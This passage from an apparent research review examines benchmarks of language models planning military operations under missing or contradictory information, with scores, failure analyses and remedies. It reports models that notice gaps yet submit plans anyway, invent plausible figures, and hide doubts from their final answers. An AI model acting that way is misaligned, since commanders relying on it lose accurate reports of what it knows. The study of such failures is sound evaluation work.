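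The documents are deliberately incomplete. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures from different sources do not match. The model is prompted to state gaps and to separate assumptions from facts. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the briefs, including items on what the commander still needs to know. A model can therefore earn points for spotting a gap, which it cannot do directly in WARBENCH.

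Briefs also lose points for certain mistakes. In one scenario, the intelligence summary attributes an attack to an Iranian proxy with only moderate confidence, and a brief that presents this as confirmed loses 9 points, the heaviest penalty. Critical items are worth 9 points, important ones 5 and minor ones 2, while mistakes subtract 5 or 9. The score is the total divided by the maximum number of positive points. Suppose a rubric has one positive item of each kind and one 9-point mistake. A brief that misses only the minor item and avoids the mistake scores 14/16 = 0.875, while one that meets all three items but makes the mistake scores 7/16 = 0.44.

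Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best of the twenty models, getting 62 percent of the items right and a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, and GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 0.505. The margins of error are about 0.08 either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra came fifth with 0.485 but made the fewest flagged mistakes, at 3.1 per brief. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger models in WARBENCH, came seventeenth.

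Models met 58 percent of the positive requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts and 33 percent when they had to infer it. They did worst at identifying the information the commander still needed, at 31 percent. In the section on known facts, they made 44 percent of the mistakes the rubric checked for. At least 60 percent of the failures on positive requirements were omissions.

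Some of the omissions come from the word limit. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, the average score rose by 0.098 and Claude Opus 5 moved into first place with 0.699. The models evidently had more relevant material than would fit in a short brief. A commander may still prefer a short brief, so choosing what to leave out is part of the skill.

MA-Bench also examined its judge more thoroughly. Four trained military planners graded 190 items and reached a majority on 164, where the judge, a version of GPT-5.6, agreed with them 78 percent of the time. The planners often disagreed among themselves. Agreement with the judge fell to 64 percent on the most serious mistakes, so the counts of mistakes are less reliable than the overall scores. In tests with judges from three companies, none favoured its own family of models by more than 0.03. That makes strong self-preference in WARBENCH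 less likely, although its rubric and judges were different.

However, MA-Bench does not vary how much information is missing or contradictory. Each scenario has one fixed set of documents, so there is no complete version to compare with and no way to calculate retention. MA-Bench also has no human-written briefs.

### WGSR-Bench and human players

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests models on 1,208 questions drawn from replays on MiaoSuan, an online wargame platform. The questions cover reading the battlefield, understanding the opponent and choosing a strategy, and one group of strategy questions deals with incomplete information. The test's strength is that it compares models with about 150 human volunteers.

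On that group, elite players scored 93.8, experts 82.1, GPT-4.1 63.1 and average players 46.5. The choice of human baseline therefore matters, because GPT-4.1 beat average players but scored 19 points below experts. The models tested are now old, so the gap to experts may have changed. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B graded the strategy answers, and a Qwen 2.5 VL model was also among those tested.

Yin and colleagues treat incomplete information as a type of question. They do not remove progressively more information from the same battle, so their scores do not measure how quickly a plan gets worse as information is lost.

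| Test | How information is imperfect | What the model produces | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARBENCH | Testers delete or replace 20 to 80 percent | A course of action | None under degradation |
| MA-Bench | One fixed set of incomplete, partly conflicting documents | A mission analysis brief | Planners check the judge but write no briefs |
| WGSR-Bench | One group of questions has incomplete information | Multiple-choice answers and strategies | About 150 volunteers |

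None of the three benchmarks makes reports progressively older. A stronger test could combine WARBENCH's graded damage to information, MA-Bench's credit for spotting gaps and WGSR-Bench's human players, and add timestamped reports and a moving enemy.

A fog-of-war stress test would be easier to build from open materials. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released their documents, rubrics, briefs and individual grades. Li and colleagues promised to open-source their evaluation environment and designed WARBENCH so others could run it on new models.

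### From a score to a decision about use

Li and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready to make tactical decisions without supervision. They want armies to buy only systems that meet strict standards, including well-calibrated uncertainty when information is fragmentary. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. WARBENCH cannot be used to certify this calibration, because none of its metrics compares a model's confidence with its accuracy.

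A good score on MA-Bench would not be enough to justify a purchase either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that higher scores mean better mission analysis. They suggest having experts judge whole briefs against the original documents, and including some human-written briefs as a reference point for the scores.

Wargame designers have long worried about misleading games. Epstein cites a working group of military analysts that contrasted a valid wargame with one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". He sees the same danger in a benchmark score that leads someone to choose the wrong system. He asks testers to publish an adjudication statement, a paragraph on how they graded the work, including how often a judge rules differently on the same work and how many rulings each conclusion is based on. Measuring that consistency for WARBENCH would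 require the three judges to grade the same degraded plans a second time.

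## What models do when information is missing

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best planner in WARBENCH. Deleting a fifth of the sentences in each scenario barely affected its score, but deleting more lowered it sharply.

| Sentences deleted | Decision quality | Drop from the previous level | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | | 100% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.08 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.22 | 62% |

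The last drop is more than twice as large as the first two together. With 60 percent of the sentences gone, Claude scored lower than the open model Llama 4 Maverick did with complete information (about 0.65, averaged over all terrain types). Li and colleagues write that all nine models collapsed in a similar non-linear way, but their text gives scores only for Claude.

Claude kept 88 percent of its score with 40 percent of the information missing and broke down somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. The test has no levels in between, so it can't locate the break more exactly. These results don't fit the paper's conclusion that performance collapses at 40 percent. That conclusion fits the test with contradictory reports better, since Claude's score fell much faster in that test.

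### Falling back on troop numbers

Li and colleagues blame the collapse on what they call heuristic simplification, in which a model that has lost too much context bases its plan on the simplest facts left. For example, if the deletions remove the terrain and the nearby civilians but leave the troop counts, models often consider only which side has more soldiers. They don't reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification.

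Counting soldiers is a particularly bad shortcut in these scenarios because many are insurgencies, in which the weaker side survives by avoiding an open fight. Models did worse on lopsided battles even when they were given all the information. Claude scored 0.95 when the sides were roughly equal and 0.76 when the advantage exceeded three to one.

Li and colleagues base this claim on a qualitative reading of the plans. They do not report how many plans showed the pattern or how the readers recognised it, and they include no plan written from a degraded prompt. A plan may also dwell on troop numbers because the prompt contains little else.

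Testers could check whether models fall back on troop numbers by doubling the enemy's troop count in both the complete and the degraded scenario, then comparing how much the plan changes in each. Even a good planner would rely more on the count when it knows little else, so experienced officers would need to plan from the same prompts for comparison. An easier check would use scores that Li and colleagues already have. If models do rely on troop numbers this way, their scores should drop most in the lopsided battles.

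### Other explanations for the collapse

The prompts repeat facts, which could explain the shape of Claude's curve. Suppose each important fact appears in three sentences, and the score falls in proportion to the share of facts lost entirely. Claude's total fall of 0.32 would then consist of successive drops of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.23.

Claude's drops were 0.02, 0.08 and 0.22. The close match proves little, because many explanations can fit three points and real prompts repeat some facts more than others. But it shows that a planner with no breaking point could produce almost the same curve.

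Random deletion may also remove the one sentence a plan depends on. If losing that sentence lowers a plan's score by 0.6 and losing any other has no effect, the average score falls by 0.22 when about 37 percent of the scenarios lose theirs. The average could fall by the same amount if every plan became slightly worse. A commander would want to know which had happened, because a system that occasionally produces a disastrous plan needs different safeguards from one that is always a little worse.

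Finally, some of the drop in score is unavoidable. In the two-road example, the ideal planner keeps 87.5 percent of its score when the patrol's report is missing, almost exactly what Claude kept at 40 percent deletion. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a planner can reason perfectly and still keep only about 88 percent of its score. Even 62 percent might be consistent with perfect reasoning if the deletions removed enough of the information the plan needed. The rubric also gives no credit for caution, so the scores can't show whether Claude recognised what it was missing.

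### Do models notice the gap?

Researchers have tested this more directly outside the military. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that can't be answered from the information given. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. A model passes by abstaining, which means declining to commit to an answer or asking for more information. For some maths and science problems, the team deleted everything before the final question, a harsher version of WARBENCH's deletions.

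Models abstained nearly perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average, regardless of size.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models for explicit reasoning made them abstain 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse even on maths and science, which their training had emphasised. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes reduced it. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for definite answers and so teaches them to give one even when they shouldn't.

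A planner also needs to know which missing fact matters. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with puzzles in which a model must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks. The description leaves out part of the starting arrangement, and in many puzzles the shortest plan depends on one missing fact, such as whether block D is on block B. The model must pick the right question from a list that averages 46 options, including "No questions needed".

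The best model, a version of Gemini 2.0, chose correctly 47 percent of the time, although the best models scored more than 90 percent on school maths problems. Weak planning explains only a little of the low score, because Gemini's accuracy rose to just 54 percent when Li, Kim and Wang counted only the puzzles it could solve with the missing fact restored.

One test mixed complete and incomplete puzzles and let the models answer "not sure". That was the right answer for 41.8 percent of the puzzles, but Gemini gave it 1.4 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6 percent and GPT-4o 0.7 percent. The models' ability to detect missing information correlated only weakly with their ability to choose the right question to ask (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

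These models are all old now, and a puzzle has no enemy and no penalty for waiting. However, the much newer models in MA-Bench also did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know.

### Noticing a gap and planning anyway

Some models detect that information is missing but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the models' written reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet fail to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones.

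*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, reports the same behavior. The models tested typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Sometimes they invented a plausible number, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated with it. The military equivalent would be to assume a typical garrison at the north bridge and allocate forces against it.

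*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask a person for help when they need it, and it includes the three closed models from WARBENCH. In one part of its failure analysis, when Claude Opus 4.6 had no tool for asking a person, 45 percent of its failures involved recognising that it couldn't complete the task but submitting its work anyway. GPT-5.4 more often pursued the wrong goal from the start, with high confidence, which accounted for 71 to 73 percent of its failures there.

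A headquarters would need different remedies for a model that writes down its doubts and then ignores them and a model that never had any. In the first case, the software could pass the doubts to the commander along with the plan. In the second, someone else has to check the reports for gaps. WARBENCH's scores don't distinguish between the two cases. Five of its nine models have a reasoning mode, but Li and colleagues report results for that mode only with complete information, so the results don't show how the models reasoned as information was removed.

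### How often models ask, and what they ask

Newer models can ask questions while they work, but many rarely do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks with missing details, running 100 sessions per model and providing a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. That is late for a battle plan, because units may already have moved.

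*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes leave out part of what they want. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent.

Most of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 the models asked in total, 24 percent concerned something the user had left out, 53 percent concerned something the user had already stated, and 23 percent had nothing to do with the requirements. Counting questions would therefore be a bad way to reward caution, especially since a staff officer who keeps having to repeat what is in the reports will soon stop answering.

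Asking a good question didn't always help. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases, while agents given the original request met the same requirements 61 percent of the time. Part of the problem is the simulated user, whose answers limit what an agent can learn. On action tasks, such questions led to success in 14 of 20 cases. The samples are small, but the results suggest that testers should check both whether the model asks and whether the answer improves its plan.

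### Prompting and training models to be careful

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to do when information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues added an instruction that described when a model should not answer. Models then abstained more often on unanswerable questions, without refusing many more answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt, however, that an instruction can fix a model's underlying difficulty reasoning about uncertainty. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned their models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was, but the reasoning models still abstained less reliably than people.

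Instructions can still affect behaviour strongly. In *PersonaCUABench*, when the user wanted to review the work first, agents that had to take an action asked a question in 78 percent of cases, mostly to get confirmation. They asked in 16 percent when the user told them to go ahead. The N'Djamena prompt in WARBENCH resembles the second case because it requires a detailed plan. Running the same degraded scenarios with an explicit invitation to ask questions would show how much of the models' tendency to go ahead without asking comes from the prompt.

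Worked examples seem to help less. Four examples made Claude 3.5 Sonnet better at detecting incomplete block puzzles in *QuestBench*, but it still did worse than it would have by labelling the same proportion of puzzles incomplete at random.

Training goes further by changing what the model earns for its answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of problems, about 60 percent of which were unanswerable, using this reward:

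reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model identifies the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then rightly abstains. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. The reward therefore trains the model to act on a gap soon after finding it.

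Abstention improved by 14.7 percent on average according to the abstract, or by 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.03, and the reasoning became 44 percent shorter. But a plain reward for correct responses also improved abstention and reduced accuracy by just 0.02, so including unanswerable problems in training may matter more than the exact reward formula. The four models still failed to abstain on some unanswerable questions, and they had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this training works for the large models a headquarters would use.

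*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline to answer and to identify what information is missing. In one of its examples, ordinary models fill in details about a patient and choose a diagnosis, while the trained model points out the missing information. In another, ordinary models invent drying times for a problem that gives no numbers. For a military staff, identifying the gap would be more useful than declining, which only stops the work. If the model points out that nobody has reported on the north bridge, the staff knows where to send a patrol.

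Training models to abstain could go too far in a military setting. Most of these tests don't penalize a model for abstaining from an unanswerable question. In the two-road example, waiting for the scouts carries a penalty of 0.30, and a model that has learned to wait whenever information is missing would incur it even when it already had enough information to go.

### How officers cope with gaps

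Human commanders usually can't abstain either. In *Coping with Uncertainty* (1997), Raanan Lipshitz and Orna Strauss studied 102 written accounts of real decisions by Israeli officers and identified five tactics for handling uncertainty: looking for more information, making assumptions, weighing the pros and cons of options, preparing for things to go wrong, and putting the uncertainty out of mind. When information was incomplete, the officers mostly relied on assumptions.

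At the river, a staff might send a patrol to the north bridge. If there were no time for that, it might assume that an enemy holding the hill above the bridge also holds the bridge, and keep a reserve in case that is wrong. John Schmitt and Gary Klein similarly told US Marines in *Fighting in the Fog* (1996) that commanders have to act under uncertainty and cannot simply eliminate it by collecting more reports.

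A model that fills a gap with a plausible guess is doing roughly what officers do. The important difference is whether the plan labels the guess as an assumption, so that someone can check it and change the plan if it is false. A better test of military planning would reward plans that label their guesses and include a reserve or a patrol to limit the damage if a guess is wrong.

Officers may not do all this well. The Israeli accounts are officers' recollections of their own decisions, so they show which tactics people use more clearly than how well those tactics work. One of the tactics is putting uncertainty out of one's mind, which sounds a lot like heuristic simplification.

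The human results from Tsvilodub and colleagues are inconclusive. They analysed answers from 83 people recruited online. These participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance but were better at recognising answerable ones. The comparison with models probably favoured the humans, because they saw examples of each kind first and chose between two labels, while the models wrote free answers.

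No published study appears to have given commanders and language models the same degraded battle scenarios. WARBENCH's fixed deletions would make such a study fairly easy to set up. Officers and models could plan from identical prompts, list their assumptions and ask one question before committing their forces.

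## What models do when reports contradict each other

Contradictory reports lowered scores in WARBENCH more than missing ones did. When the testers made 40 percent of a scenario's tactical data points contradictory, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, compared with 0.84 with complete information. It scored 0.74 when they deleted 40 percent of the sentences, and still scored 0.52 when they deleted 60 percent. Contradictions reduced the score of Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three laptop models, from 0.17 to 0.06. Claude kept 57 percent of its score and Llama kept 35 percent, although Llama's score had little room to fall.

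Contradictions also did damage sooner than deletions. Deleting a fifth of the sentences lowered Claude's score by only 0.02, whereas Li and colleagues describe a steep fall as soon as any contradictions were introduced. The repeated facts in the prompts may explain part of this. If a prompt gives the number of tank rounds twice, deleting one mention does no harm, but changing one leaves two figures and no obvious way to choose between them.

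Li and colleagues write that when two reports conflict, models tend to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other, when they should question the sources or plan more cautiously. As with heuristic simplification, they don't say how many plans had this problem.

### Whether the true report was still there

The explanation works only if the models could see both accounts, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the testers added the false reports to the true ones or replaced the true ones.

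The two-road example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the testers tamper with the patrol's report in 40 percent of cases:

| What happens to 40 percent of the reports | What the planner does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the patrol | 0.80 |
| Testers delete them | Holds when it has no report | 0.76 |
| Testers add an equally credible opposite report | Holds when the two disagree | 0.76 |
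| Testers add an equally credible opposite report | Picks one at random when they disagree | 0.68 |
| Testers replace them with the opposite report | Trusts the only report it has | 0.56 |

When testers add a report that contradicts an existing one, a good planner does no worse than if the existing report had been deleted, because it can ignore both. Any further drop in performance comes from bad reasoning. When testers replace true reports with false ones, the planner does worse than in either of the other cases, even if it reasons correctly. Only a planner that knew about the tampering would avoid this drop.

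Claude's score was 0.26 lower with contradictions than with deletions at the same ratio. Claude may have reasoned poorly, or the prompts may have contained false reports that it had no way to detect, or both. The models probably saw some open contradictions, because the prompts repeat facts, but we can't tell from the scores how many.

The two ratios also measure different things, since a sentence may contain three tactical data points or none. A 40 percent contradiction ratio may therefore affect more of the information than a 40 percent deletion ratio. Testers could settle most of this by running both versions on the same data points and counting the plans that mention the conflict.

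### Spotting a conflict and writing about it

Outside military settings, models are fairly good at detecting contradictions when asked to look for them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a text into single claims and has a language model judge whether each source document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

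In the river example, the claim "the south bridge is intact" would be in conflict, because the drone operator's report supports it and the patrol's report contradicts it. The more careful claim "the drone operator saw an intact bridge, but the patrol saw a missing span" would not be in conflict, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 2,293 cases drawn from existing collections of conflicting documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90 percent of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2 percent of the cases without one. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the model's errors and traced 28 to wrong labels in the data.

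Models did much worse at conveying conflicts in their own writing. Liu and colleagues took 100 topics on which web pages disagree, gave models the pages and asked for a three-paragraph report. On average, 51 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports conflicted with at least one of the pages. Telling it to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement lowered the figure to 50 percent, and with a detailed set of rules it was also 50 percent. The same detailed rules raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 54 to 56 percent.

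These figures probably understate how well the instructions worked. If a report attributes one claim to one page and the opposite claim to another, the method may split the statement into two claims and count both as conflicted. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened under the detailed rules. Good intelligence summaries also attribute conflicting claims to their sources, so a headquarters would have to adjust the method before using it to check summaries.

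In another experiment, some models rarely declined to choose. For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and nothing in the prompt settled which was right. When "Can't be answered" was one of the possible answers, eight models gave it an average probability below 10 percent, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50 percent. All 13 models are older than the six large models in WARBENCH, and they had to answer without explicit reasoning.

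### How intelligence staffs grade reports

Intelligence staffs have long had a way to record how far they trust a report. In the system that NATO armies use, a letter grades the source and a number grades the information:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
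| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The source and the information get separate grades because good sources sometimes pass on bad information. A scout with an excellent record who repeats a villager's rumour might get a B4. A stranger who phones in a sighting that aerial photographs confirm might get an F1. F and 6 mean only that the analyst has no basis for a judgement. A model that read F as the worst grade would wrongly discard the stranger's report.

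However, the grades are verbal, and the best choice can depend on how often a source is right. A "fairly reliable" source could be right 60 percent of the time or 70 percent. When the patrol and the drone operator disagreed about the ambush, the company should have followed the patrol if the drone operator was right 60 percent of the time and held if he was right 70 percent.

Trained people don't read the grades consistently either. For *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975), Michael Samet asked US Army intelligence personnel to put numbers on the grades. Their answers varied widely, and they gave more weight to the information's grade than to the source's. To test whether a model weighs sources correctly, testers should therefore give it each source's track record, such as "right in 16 of the last 20 reports", and use the letter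 grades only to test whether it understands staff conventions.

### Which source a model believes

The published experiments on language models use cruder cues than these grades. Schuster and colleagues named a source above each of their two tables. It could be an invented government agency, newspaper, social media account or private person. They then measured how far the names changed the model's answer:

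preference = *P*(answer A with the sources named) − *P*(answer A without them)

Subtracting the second probability removes any bias the model already had toward answer A. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders, so that an effect of order would not be mistaken for a preference for one source.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven trusted governments and newspapers more than private persons and social media accounts, and the overall ranking put government ahead of newspapers. The models also favored newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

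That ranking could mislead a battle staff, though it may be sensible for looking up a date of birth. A private on patrol who can see the north bridge knows more about it than a ministry does. A model that also favors institutional sources in military planning might choose yesterday's headquarters summary over a message from the only person at the bridge. Nobody appears to have tested this, but researchers could easily do so by swapping the source labels on two conflicting reports and checking whether the plan changes.

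Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for that check. Schuster and colleagues compared 15 kinds of source pairing across the 13 models, for a total of 195 combinations. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually gave the same preference they had shown when resolving conflicts, but more strongly. In 38 combinations, though, they stated the opposite preference.

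Whether a report is in words or numbers can also affect which one a model follows. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models 16 readings of an invented risk level, taken a minute apart, and a written summary that contradicted them. The models had to predict whether the next value would be high or low, and only one source was right. Nearly all the models could answer from either source alone. With both, the four Qwen3 models consistently favoured the numbers, while Llama and Mistral leaned towards the text. Some Qwen3 models did worse than chance when the text was correct.

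Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, found a similar bias in larger models. They took questions with known answers and supplied evidence in two forms. One was a short passage in the style of Wikipedia, and the other was a bare record of two names and the relation between them, such as a film and the place where a director shot it. Then they falsified one or the other. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answer when either form of evidence was enough on its own:

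| Model | Both correct | Short record false | Passage false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 32% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 33% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 8% | 52% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that doesn't already know the answer has no sure way to tell which evidence is false. Averaged over the two kinds of falsification, GPT-5.1 kept 48 percent of its original accuracy, about what it would keep by choosing at random. But all three models favoured the short records, so their choices were not random.

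This is worrying for a planner like COA-GPT, which receives each enemy unit as a short record of its type and position. If the record is wrong and a patrol's written message is right, the planner may still favour the record because of its format. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the bias. Zhao and colleagues found that it could push models towards the text, which helps only when the text is correct. They tested twelve models, including some specialised in reasoning, and report the same basic failure to identify the trustworthy evidence across models.

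### Newer reports and stated reliability

Carletti and colleagues also tested two cues that a good planner should use. In one setting, the sources covered different periods, both had timestamps, and the newer one was always right. In another, the sources covered the same period, one was visibly damaged, and the other was always right. Most models did considerably better with timestamps than with signs of damage.

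This suggests that a model used in a headquarters may follow the newest report even when it comes from a bad source. However, no prompt paired a new report from a poor source with an older one from a good source, which is the case that matters most. A model that always followed the newest report would have scored perfectly in the timestamp setting.

The signs of damage were also less explicit than an intelligence grade. Carletti and colleagues added a note to the text that the observations were incomplete or corrupted. They blanked out half the numerical readings at random, but left the model to infer that the series was less trustworthy. The result would be more convincing if both sources had carried the same plain statement of how often they were right.

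The order of the evidence in the prompt had a large effect in nearly every setting, and models tended to rely on whatever came last. A report's place in the file usually carries no information about the enemy, so a plan that changes when the reports are shuffled reveals a reasoning error. Testers can detect this error without knowing the right answer. A headquarters could run this check on its own system in an afternoon, provided each report has a timestamp that preserves the sequence of events.

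### Why three copies count as one report

If a drone operator's report reaches a headquarters through a battalion, a brigade and an allied liaison officer, the headquarters has three reports of one observation, and the copies should not make it more confident. Under Bayes' rule, each new report multiplies the odds that its claim is true by how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A report from a drone operator who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A copy would be the same whether the original was right or wrong, so it multiplies them by 1.

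Suppose a patrol that is right 80 percent of the time reports an ambush on the east road, while *n* copies of a report from a drone operator who is right 60 percent of the time put it on the west road. The odds that the patrol is right are 4/1.5, or 2.67 to 1, regardless of the number of copies. A planner that mistakes the copies for independent reports calculates 4/1.5ⁿ instead. With three copies, it gives the patrol a 54 percent chance of being right and holds the company in place, which does little harm. With six, it gives the drone operator a 74 percent chance of being right and sends the company down the east road, which actually has only a 27 percent chance of being clear.

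Language models are prone to this error. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts, their most and least trusted sources, and compared three layouts. They measured how far each layout changed the model's preference from the one it had when a single account opposed the agency:

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 points |
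| Two accounts named above one table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |

Repeating a table adds no new evidence, unlike a second account from an independent witness. Yet repeating a table from the same account moved the models 30 points, while a second account name by itself moved them only 6. In the layouts with a repeated table, all 13 models ended up preferring social media to the government. In most cases, repeating a table with no named source also overrode their usual preference for attributed information.

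People have a version of this weakness, called the illusory truth effect. Hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate, sometimes even when the listener knows the source is poor. A staff officer reading the same three documents might also become too confident, but an officer can phone the brigade and ask where its report came from.

Some copies are harder to recognise because they contain new words. In another test, Carletti and colleagues added a forecast from an external tool to the prompt and told the model that the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see. The forecast was always wrong. Results were the worst in the study, and Qwen3 and Gemma often had close to zero accuracy when the observations came before the forecast. The forecast misled Llama and Mistral much less. A forecast can add useful analysis, but it is not a second observation, and neither is a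 software-generated threat assessment included in a planner's prompt with the sightings it is based on.

A grade of 1, "confirmed by other sources", is especially prone to error when one report repeats another. An analyst who finds a drone operator's claim in a brigade summary may mark it as confirmed, and everyone further up the chain then sees it with the highest credibility grade. The grade is sound only if the analyst has traced the two reports to different observers.

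### Remedies and what they gained

All the remedies with published results come from question answering, so their gains may not carry over to battle plans.

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling models to identify the sources for each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases models still departed from the preferences they had shown without repetition.

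Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma 3 4B and trained an adjusted copy of it on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × *D*(original on plain prompt, copy on plain prompt) + 0.8 × *D*(original on plain prompt, copy on repeated prompt)

where *D* measures how far two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour, and the second penalises it for answering differently when a table appears twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points when a government source faced an unattributed one. The model's preference for the government source without repetition shrank as well, from 29.6 to 21.5. The training used only newspapers and private persons, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the model had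 not trained on.

Removing copies before they reach the model would be simpler. Schuster and colleagues point out that this would solve the problem in their experiment but is harder with real documents, because writers reword what they copy. Military reports have an advantage because each can carry an identifier for the original sighting. Software could then group everything that stems from one drone flight, as long as nobody drops the identifier when writing a summary.

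Liu and colleagues tested a different approach, in which the model answers, checks its answer for conflicts and then answers again with the list of conflicts in front of it. They used questions about common misconceptions, with two possible answers and ten web pages for each:

| Model | Web pages only | Told to weigh the evidence | Shown the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
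| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The overall gains are small because most answers were already right. Where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 right ones wrong. GPT-4.1 mini corrected only 16 of 43 and made 8 of 207 wrong. In one such case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated otherwise. Pointing out a conflict to a model doesn't show which source is reliable. When Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate the pages' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose by only another 0.2 points.

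The check also takes time, since the software must compare every claim with every source report. A brief with 50 claims and 12 source reports needs 600 comparisons. A staff with an hour has time for that, but a company commander under fire doesn't and might have the software check only the few claims on which the plan depends.

Zhao and colleagues had models list every plausible answer and explain the evidence for each before choosing one. On questions that required both forms of evidence, with false short records mixed in, this improved GPT-4o's scores by 20 percent relative to a prompt that only warned of conflicts. Open-Mistral-7B's score almost tripled. The method helped most but not all of the models they tested.

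This last method suits military planning. The model could draft one plan in case the south bridge is intact and another in case its middle span is gone, then look for opening moves that suit both. Sending engineers with the lead company might be one. The commander would then see the contradiction in the plan and would not have to trust the model to resolve it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

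None of these methods helps if the planner receives a single false report and nothing to contradict it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, US forces received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

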